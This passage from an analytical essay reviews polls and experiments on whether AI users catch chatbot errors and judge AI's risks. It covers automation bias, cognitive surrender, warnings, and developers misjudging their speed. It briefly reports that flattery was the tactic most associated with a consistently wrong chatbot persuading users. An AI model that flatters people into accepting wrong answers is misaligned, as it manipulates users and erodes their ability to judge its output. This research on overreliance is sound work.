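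A provider who cited these people's acceptance would have to meet their conditions. One respondent valued AI for writing complicated texts but wanted a human being to check them first. Her answer, or his, is no support for a tool that sends unchecked letters to a landlord. (It also costs money to meet such conditions, and a tool that needs a lawyer behind it may no longer help the people who could not afford one.)

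Kieslich and colleagues also looked at what predicted acceptance. People who thought AI fair were more accepting, but how often they used generative AI and how much they felt they knew about it made no statistically significant difference. This is a reason not to assume that users accept legal AI, but it doesn't prove that use is irrelevant. The measure of fairness included a question about whether AI's recommendations were trustworthy. If using AI makes people trust it and trust makes them accept it, controlling for this measure would hide much of the effect of use.

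### Who admits to not checking

Gillespie and colleagues' most quoted finding is that 66% of employees have relied on AI output at work without evaluating the information. The figure comes from the survey's section on AI at work, so it does not describe the public at large. It covers everyone who did not answer "never" when asked how often they had done this, including the 24% who said "rarely". The other 42% had done so at least sometimes.

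That is still a lot of people, and anyone embarrassed about it had a reason to understate it. In the same part of the survey, 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI (25% rarely and 31% at least sometimes). The researchers also found that employees who trusted AI more tended to examine its output less critically.

None of this shows how much of the unchecked reliance was overtrust, because some tasks, like Priya's question about the bus, may not be worth checking. To find out, the researchers would have needed to ask what the task was, how bad a mistake would have been and who it would have affected.

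### Using what one does not trust

Many people use AI without much trust in it. This need not be a contradiction, although Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, calls it a striking one and says Americans are adopting AI with "deep hesitation, not deep trust". Someone can ask a half-trusted chatbot when the last bus leaves and check the timetable if the answer seems odd.

The polls contain some evidence that people are selective in this way. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% of respondents had used AI to research things they were curious about, but only 20% had used it for medical advice. In the AP-NORC poll, only 12% had used or planned to use it to find out how to vote. Caution isn't the only possible explanation, because fewer people need medical or voting advice. If caution is the main one, the second premise is stronger, because people would be weighing the stakes before using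 a system they know to be fallible. But their choices would then justify only the uses they had chosen, most of which seem fairly harmless.

Low trust may also have little to do with wrong answers. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 65% of people believed in AI's technical ability, such as its accuracy, but only 52% thought it safe, secure and ethically sound. Someone who worries about her privacy could report low trust in AI and still have good reason to rely on it for a recipe.

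Other explanations are worse for the argument. Pressure at work may account for some employees' use of AI, since 48% were concerned about being left behind if they did not use it. Use has also grown while opinion has become less favorable. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the share of people who thought its benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50% to 41%. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021.

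It is also possible that people are wary when a pollster asks about AI but much less wary when they are reading a fluent answer. If so, we could infer little about their behavior from their stated doubts, and experiments would be a better guide.

Whichever explanation is right, low trust supports the argument's first premise but weakens its third. Three-quarters of Americans say they can trust AI's information only some of the time or hardly ever, which supports the premise that people know AI makes mistakes. But the third premise is that the same people trust the providers, and Americans are wary of the companies as well as the output.

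### What a poll leaves out

Polls may record opinions that people formed on the spot. Eileen Yam, who studies public opinion about AI, told 80,000 Hours that AI is not at the front of most people's minds, and that around 20% choose "not sure" on some questions when that option is offered. The other answers offered can also affect the results. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, 55% said more harm. Gallup asked about society in general and let people answer that AI does equal amounts of good and harm. More than half chose that answer, and 39% said more harm.

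Few respondents can give an informed judgement. About half of those in the 47 countries did not know that common applications such as social media use AI, although 90% used social media. None of these polls gave people an error rate to consider.

A poll also cannot give consent on anyone's behalf. If 72% of people accept the use of AI, Omar may be among the other 28%. Even if he is among the 72%, he has not agreed to his doctor asking a chatbot for his dose. Governments should still give public opinion some weight when they decide about risks to people like him. Polls would be more useful to them if pollsters asked about one use of one system and told people how often the system was wrong, who would be hurt and what would happen without it.

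## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

Someone who tells a pollster that AI is often wrong may still accept a medication dose from a chatbot. Experiments with planted errors show what people do with bad advice, so they are the most direct test available of the second premise, that people who use an unreliable system have judged the risk. A person who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one may still have good reason to rely on the system overall, but she has not judged the particular answer she received.

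### Automation bias before chatbots

Psychologists first studied the problem in aircraft cockpits. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues described automation bias and divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, Omar's doctor might never look at his kidney test because the prescribing software did not flag his gabapentin. In an *error of commission*, a person follows the machine's advice despite good evidence against it, as the doctor would if the software recommended too high a dose and she prescribed it with the test result open on her desk.

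Skitka, Mosier and Kevin Burdick found both kinds of error in a 1999 study that used a simulated flight task. Students monitored instruments that were always right. Some also had an automated aid that was usually right, and they did worse than those with only the instruments. They missed events that the aid did not report, and they followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it.

In the best-known demonstration, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, and for half of them it performed badly on the way. They then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 people followed the robot's directions to an exit they didn't know, although they could have left the way they came in. The robot's poor performance a few minutes earlier seems to have made no difference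 to those who had seen it. In small follow-up tests, most people did not leave the way they came in even when the robot pointed them towards a dark room with no visible exit. The participants may have suspected that the fire was not real, and a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting might still give correct directions to a fire exit.

A chatbot also explains its answers in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests that this could make automation bias more likely, though none of the studies it covers tested the idea directly.

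### Shaw and Nave's hidden errors

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports a large set of experiments on reasoning with a chatbot, with 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers. The questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. A typical question of this kind says that a coat and a scarf cost £110 together and the coat costs £100 more than the scarf, then asks for the price of the scarf. Many people say £10, but the correct answer is £5.

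In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could, if they wanted, consult ChatGPT in a window beside each question. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, which Shaw and Nave summarise as a gain of 25 points and a loss of 15. (These figures include the questions on which people had the chatbot but didn't open it, which were nearly half.)

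People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it, although about half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence separately for each answer, and they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

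Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, in which the user adopts the chatbot's answer as her own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the user hands over one step but does the rest of the reasoning herself. However, the experiments recorded people's answers but not their thoughts, so they can't show how much anyone scrutinised an answer before accepting it.

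### How often people followed the wrong answer

Sources report two figures for how often people followed a wrong answer, about 80% and 73%, and both are correct. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed a wrong answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw gave this figure to PsyPost for *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, and rounded it up to "over 80%" in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. The lower figure, 73.2%, pools all three experiments. It includes some people whom the researchers paid for right answers and told about their mistakes. These people followed wrong answers only 58% of the time.

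In another 7.1% of the pooled cases, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answer but gave a different wrong answer. In the remaining 19.7%, they noticed the error and corrected it.

Both figures leave out people who never opened the chat. In the first experiment, people opened it on 52.8% of the questions where it was set to be wrong. They therefore followed its wrong advice on about 42% of those questions (0.528 × 0.798).

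The follow rate also exaggerates how many people the chatbot misled. Its wrong answers were the tempting ones that people often give on this test anyway, and people working alone got 54% of the questions wrong. A better measure is the drop in accuracy, which was 14.3 points over all questions, or about 27 points if attributed only to the questions on which people opened the chat. So the chatbot led people to miss roughly 27 of every 100 questions on which they opened it that they would otherwise have got right, assuming they were otherwise as good at the questions as everyone else. Most of the others who followed it would probably have been wrong without it.

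### When access helps despite weak checking

Whether the chatbot does more good than harm depends on how often it is right. If that share is *p*, access raises the average score when

25 × *p* > 15 × (1 − *p*)

which means when *p* is more than 37.5%. (With the unrounded scores, the break-even is 36.2%.) A chatbot that was right 90% of the time would raise the average score by about 21 points, if people treated it in the same way. The experiment therefore shows weak checking without showing net harm, and even at the 50% accuracy that Shaw and Nave gave it, the chatbot would have helped slightly on average.

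The chatbot was right half the time, so someone who copied all its answers would have scored 50%, a little more than the average person scored alone. Deferring to it was therefore not obviously foolish, but people could have done better by checking the arithmetic, which takes a few seconds for the scarf question.

The calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. If each mistake the chatbot caused did four times as much harm as each one it prevented, the break-even would rise to about 71%. That could happen with drug doses, if parents who guess usually give slightly too little and a chatbot's rare errors double the dose.

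### Time pressure

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per question. Among people without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice had an accuracy of 71.3% when it was right, which was higher than that of people with no chatbot and no time limit. When the chatbot was wrong, their accuracy was 12.1%, much lower than that of people who had the same limit but no chatbot.

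The comparison between users and non-users is confounded because people chose how much to use the chatbot, and frequent users trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less. The time limit, however, was assigned at random, and it hardly changed how often people followed a wrong answer (74.6% without the limit, 72.3% with it). It did make people who rejected a wrong answer less likely to find the right one. Omar's doctor, with ten minutes for each patient, might therefore doubt a dose and still fail to correct it.

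### Money and feedback

In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether they had got it right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without payment or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were more selective, not just more suspicious.

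Shaw and Nave conclude that payment and feedback reduced surrender without ending it. The scores also support a gloomier reading. The paid group did better at everything, including the one question each person had to answer without the chatbot, so they had more right answers to lose by following the chatbot's errors.

| Group | Accuracy alone | With chatbot right | With chatbot wrong | Break-even |
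|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The last column is the share of answers the chatbot must get right before access helps on average. Wrong chatbot answers lowered scores by about 12 points in the unpaid group and about 19 in the paid group. People who try hard and can do the task need a more accurate chatbot before access helps them, even though they check its answers more. These break-even shares are uncertain because each person in the third experiment answered only one question without the chatbot.

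The design also combines money with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. Two later sets of experiments separate them.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), money alone did fairly little to make people with a chatbot say they didn't know an answer. The 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that their chatbot almost always got wrong, and people could always decline to answer. In one experiment, 32% of responses were "I don't know" or the equivalent without the chatbot, and 2% with it. When people won 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, the figures were 41% and 8%.

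Payment made people ask for advice a little less often, and it raised the share of right answers among those with the chatbot from 11% to 16%. But people without the chatbot got 27% or 28% right, so some of those with it must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. In the experiment that measured confidence, unpaid people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it.

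Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but that doesn't quite follow, since participants had no way to know that the researchers had picked the questions to defeat the chatbot. Someone who has never seen *Momo* could reasonably suppose that a chatbot knows more about it than she does. Her being so sure of the answer is harder to defend. The result also held when the advice appeared unrequested, as summaries do above search results. In that case, the share of unpaid responses that were "I don't know" fell from 35% to 1%.

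Feedback seems to help people catch errors more than money does. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science and logic questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they accepted the advice of a consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and of a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they accepted the right one's advice 38% of the time and the wrong one's 48%, so they had not learned which to believe.

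In the first experiment, some people had four conversations with a chatbot that was wrong every time, and they found this out after each one. They then discussed a fifth question, about which they were fairly unsure. Despite the feedback, the chatbot still persuaded 61% of them, although they knew by then that it was often wrong and said so in a survey afterwards. Jones and colleagues also found that a conversation persuaded people substantially more than simply stating the chatbot's answer, which supports the worry about fluent prose. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading people.

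Ordinary users are usually closer to the group without feedback. Priya is an exception, because she finds out that night whether the last bus has gone. But if Ruth falls over three weeks after a chatbot told her that her dose was fine, she may well blame the carpet rather than the dose.

### Doctors with AI training

Doctors have expertise that the average participant in the cartoon turtle experiment lacked, and hospitals can train them to use AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether trained doctors resist bad advice. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half saw the unaltered recommendations. For the other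 half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

After statistical adjustment, the doctors offered flawed recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their unadjusted average was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, scores fell by about 28 points on each case with a flawed recommendation. The effect on doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger, since only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

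Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these doctors from ChatGPT's errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points too, or 30. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether advice that was wrong half the time was worse than no advice. A separate trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests that it may not have been. In that trial, trained doctors scored 71.4% with an AI model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. The cases may have been harder, but with a gap of nearly 30 points, bad advice could lower scores considerably and still leave doctors doing better than they would without AI.

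Experience gives only partial protection against a machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced readers from about 82% to 46%.

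*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, tested a way to help doctors decide which recommendations to doubt. It randomly assigned 72 trained doctors to see ChatGPT's recommendations for six cases either alone or with two additions. These were the chatbot's general accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other AI models. Three of the six recommendations again had serious planted errors. The doctors who saw the additions scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

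This is encouraging, but the interval runs from a trivial improvement to a large one. The 7.6 and the earlier 14 don't show that the lights undid half the damage, because the two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT. The lights also work only if the other models detect the error. Those models could presumably detect errors that researchers had written into one model's advice, but they may miss mistakes that AI models tend to share, and a doctor who followed a green light would then be relying on three models that had missed the error.

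### Warnings

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes, and providers often point to it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such notices on a made-up medical task. People diagnosed pictures of tissue samples by deciding whether each had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI system labelled 60 samples and made ten errors, mislabelling every sample of one type in which the numbers of dark and light cells were fairly close.

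In the first experiment, 175 students were split into three groups. Beforehand, one group read that 20% of the system's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the third read nothing about its accuracy. The groups then misclassified 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively, of the samples that the system got wrong. The only significant difference was between the students who read "20% wrong" and those who read nothing, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted task. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise errors than accuracy, but the evidence for that is weak because the difference between the two messages was not statistically significant.

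Afterwards the students estimated how often the system had been wrong. Those who had received no information guessed 22% on average, the closest to the actual rate of 17%, yet they had followed its errors most often. This is a problem for the defence's first premise, that knowing AI systems err is the first step to judging the risk, because these students had noticed roughly how often the system erred and still accepted many of its errors.

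A general warning worked about as well as a number. In the second experiment, some of the 198 participants read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. They misclassified about 17% of the samples that the system got wrong, compared with about 30% for people who didn't read the warning. In the third experiment, people with the system's help made more errors than people without it, even after a warning. But the task was so easy that people got nearly everything right alone, so the system could hardly help them.

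In the first experiment, the warning did not seem to make people reject good advice, which is the obvious danger. But the small print under a chat box may not work as well, because Vicente and Matute showed their message just before the task, and anyone in doubt could look at the cells. Jones and colleagues also told their participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically. Many followed its advice anyway, perhaps because they had little to check it against. Participants had averaged 49% on the two-option questions by themselves, no better than chance. A warning probably does most good where people can check the answer, and Ruth can't check her dose by looking at the capsule.

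Other designs express uncertainty in the answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a finding that people are less likely to accept a wrong answer that begins with something like "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depends on the exact phrasing. Some software instead makes users stop and think. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people who worked through an AI system's assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who considered "what if" questions missed the most. A provider would therefore have to test whether the method it uses helps people catch errors.

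Vicente and Matute note that explaining an AI system's reasoning reduced overreliance in some studies and increased it in others.

### When people ignore good advice

Other research finds that people can also rely on machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, often their own. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. They seemed to forgive human errors more readily than the model's.

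In experiments reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two results are compatible, because people seem to start with a good opinion of the machine and become averse to it only when they see it fail. Jones and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since reliance on the chatbot was high from the start and fell only when people had evidence that it was wrong. Jones and colleagues also found that people followed a chatbot more than a human adviser (83% against 65%).

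This makes it hard to say whether users benefit from seeing errors. A parent who learns that a chatbot got one dose wrong may check the next one against the leaflet, or may go back to guessing. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how a chatbot's warmth and its users' characteristics affect how much they rely on it, points out that rejecting correct advice can do as much harm as accepting wrong advice, though researchers have studied it less.

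Doctors may have underused good advice in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty American doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors had an AI model to help them. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls this sobering for people who hope that doctors and AI will work well together. If the doctors with the model had copied its answers, they would have scored about 14 points higher, which is about as much as bad advice lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan.

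They may have failed to get good advice rather than rejected it, since many had little practice in asking an AI model questions. The trained doctors in Pakistan gained 27.5 points from access. This fits with other evidence, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that AI helps doctors more when they have had training. But the doctors in Pakistan also started from a much lower score, so they had more to gain. Even they scored 11.5 points lower than the model alone.

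Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine is wrong. If so, human checking works worst on tasks that AI does better than people, which are the ones where a deployer has most reason to use it.

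### From the laboratory to ordinary work

These experiments depend on planted errors, which can be much more common than errors in ordinary use. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time, whereas the better assistants make serious errors in perhaps 5% to 10% of answers to ordinary factual questions. People who see errors as often as Shaw and Nave's participants did should probably become suspicious. They would have less reason to check if errors were rarer, so people could catch an even smaller share of errors outside the laboratory, although there would be far fewer to catch.

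Whether people catch an error also depends on the kind of error. Shaw and Nave chose wrong answers that people find tempting, and Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that people could rarely answer. People would be more likely to catch a chatbot's mistake if it told a cook to boil an egg for an hour. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, so a single catch rate for all tasks would mean little.

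Low stakes are the most serious limitation of these experiments. Even Shaw and Nave's paid participants could earn only 20 cents and a lottery ticket per question. If the chatbot is wrong half the time and people working alone answer correctly 46% of the time, checking its answer earns them about 5 cents on average (0.5 × 0.46 × 20), ignoring the lottery. Many people could reasonably decide that this isn't worth a minute of their time. The doctors had their professional pride at stake, but no patient could die from their mistakes.

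However, people with more at stake can be tired, hurried or short of alternatives, as a parent at two in the morning often is. The experiments were also too short to show whether people who use a system for months learn its weaknesses or lose some of the skill they need to notice them.

A trial in real clinics gives some reason for optimism. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the assessments of a chatbot called PreA. They trained a program to distinguish notes by doctors who had PreA's help from notes by those who didn't, and it did little better than chance. The two groups also showed no detectable difference in their diagnoses, tests and treatment plans. The researchers call this compelling evidence that doctors were not adopting the chatbot's output directly. It is good evidence against wholesale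 copying, but it can't show how many errors the doctors would have caught, because the researchers did not plant errors in real patients' care.

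## Studies of what people believe AI can do

People who miss a chatbot's mistakes may still have judged its risks sensibly if they know roughly how often it is wrong. An airline passenger can't inspect the engines, but she can weigh the risk of flying if she knows how rarely planes crash. The second premise of the defence therefore depends on users having roughly correct beliefs about what AI can do. Researchers have compared such beliefs with AI's performance in several ways and found both overestimates and underestimates.

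### Knowing less and wanting it more

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found this expectation among 64% to 74% of each of the four groups they asked. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

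The seven studies mostly found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI, read a report that ChatGPT had written, and rated how much they would use such a tool for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Students who got ten more test questions right gave ratings about half a point lower on average. In another study, of 401 adults, people who knew less about AI reported using it more often over the previous six months. Differences in general knowledge and in readiness to adopt new technology did not explain this.

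In a survey of 1,000 people, Tully and colleagues found that those who knew less about AI were slightly keener to use it, even though they rated it as less capable and feared it more. They were also more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at it, which seems to account for their interest. For example, someone who doesn't know how a program could predict whether a joke is funny may think it has a sense of humour and find that wonderful. But for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it.

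This is a worse problem for the second premise than overestimation would be. If people are keener on AI while thinking it less capable and more frightening, their use of it is a poor guide to how they weigh its benefits against its risks. A defender could reply that wonder is itself a benefit, which is reasonable when AI writes a poem but not when it calculates a drug dose. The studies also show only correlations, some of them small, so teaching people about AI might not make them less keen. Still, companies have a motive not to teach them. Tully and colleagues suggest that firms may benefit from targeting customers who know less, while the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that stressing AI's "magic" may lead customers to overestimate it.

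### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A language model assigns a probability to each answer it might give. Users don't normally see this probability, but it is a fair guide to whether the answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether users could judge the answers as accurately as the model's probabilities do. They showed 301 Americans a model's answers to quiz questions, usually with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

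The score for these judgements is how often a randomly chosen right answer was rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%, whereas the models' own probabilities scored 75% to 78%. The explanations therefore left out much of the available information about which answers were doubtful.

On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. This was partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, and the models got only 50% to 55% of them right. Anyone used to better answers in everyday use would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions is a weaker explanation for people's failure to tell right answers from wrong ones, since the models' probabilities separated the two much better on the same questions.

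Across the three models, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the briefest replies, which gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". That difference could easily be chance. For one model, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34.

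People paid attention when a model said it was unsure. When the researchers kept only cases where the wording matched the model's own probability, people's confidence followed accuracy more closely. Their answers didn't improve, though, because most knew too little to find better ones. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Wording that reflects the model's uncertainty could help Ruth more than it helped them, because she can ring a pharmacist about her gabapentin if the chatbot sounds unsure.

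The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now well out of date. Newer models make fewer errors, but users may be no better at recognising the errors that remain.

### Expecting help because it is AI

The label "AI" can raise people's expectations even when there is no AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2023), Thomas Kosch, Robin Welsch and colleagues falsely told some people that an adaptive AI system was supporting them while they solved word puzzles. These people expected to do better than they would without support, and they still believed this after doing the puzzles. In a 2024 experiment, Agnes Kloft, Welsch and colleagues told some participants that an AI system would make their performance worse, but they still expected to do well.

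The experiments show that people can be satisfied with an AI system that contributes nothing, so a user's report that a system helped her is weak evidence that it did. Participants had some reason to believe what a researcher told them, though, and high expectations may have helped them, since those who expected more solved more puzzles.

People can also be overconfident when AI does help them. Welsch and others at Aalto University in Finland gave about 500 people logic questions from the US law school admission test, and half of them used ChatGPT. People did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done, even though the researchers had promised extra pay for accurate estimates, according to the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology's news item *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. Most users asked ChatGPT only once per question, often by pasting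 the question in, so they had little to judge its answer by.

Normally the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves most. This pattern disappeared when people used ChatGPT, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI were more overconfident than others. This Aalto finding and Tully and colleagues' results can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because the two teams measured different things. Tully and colleagues tested what people knew and asked how willing they were to use AI, while the Aalto team measured how people rated their own knowledge and scores. Someone could know how a neural network works, be selective about using one, and still misjudge how well she did with its help.

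The Aalto participants were right to use ChatGPT if they wanted a higher score. Their mistake would matter more when they had to decide what to do next, such as whether to ask a colleague to check the work.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known study comparing how much users think AI helps them with how much it does. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut task time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI.

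These developers were experts who had worked both with and without AI, yet they were wrong about whether it saved them time. One reason may be that they did each task only once, so they never saw how long a task done with AI would have taken without it. Most people who use AI can't make that comparison either.

In METR (2025), METR's staff soon noted the obvious risk that readers would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools were not generally useful. By early 2026, METR no longer thought that the slowdown applied to current tools. METR (2026) reported a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones.

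| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Either of the later results could be due to chance, but the second trial probably understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had left out some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

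Other evidence from 2026 also suggests that the gains are now real, and possibly large. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, people using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how fast people would have been without AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI sped up nothing else, then under a standard economic model their total output would be about 2.8 times (the square root of eight) what it was before. If AI also writes almost twice as many lines to do the same job, his estimate falls to around two. His final estimate is about 2.5, though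 some of his colleagues disagree.

Developers' own estimates are probably still too high. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more valuable it made their work were between 1.4 and two times. Part of the difference may come from quick jobs that were never worth doing by hand, such as an interactive dashboard that adds little to a project. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of added value. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of ten times or more. It could see public results for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

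A developer can also be right about her own speed and still overlook extra work for her colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms and found that AI made coding more productive, but the amount of software the firms produced did not increase as much. When developers used AI agents, which can carry out longer tasks by themselves, colleagues spent more time reviewing code and sent more of it back for revision.

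### Forecasts that were too low

People who overrate what AI has done for them may still underestimate how fast it is improving. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

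Some forecasts of AI progress were far too low. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

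One mistake Todd admits to is treating progress as addition when it was closer to multiplication. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% may expect 6% next, but if the score is doubling, the next figures are 8% and 16%. Even people who follow the subject for a living can fall behind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that AI models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He still thinks that was probably true when he wrote it, but by August 2026 he thought the models were close.

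Todd scored mainly benchmarks and revenue, and he notes that forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or the wider economy so far. AI looks less capable on ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that projections from benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of the tasks AI can handle in practice. At an 80% success rate, he puts the projected length at 33 times what OpenAI's internal data show and 41 times what Google's show. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that when Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six leading models real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

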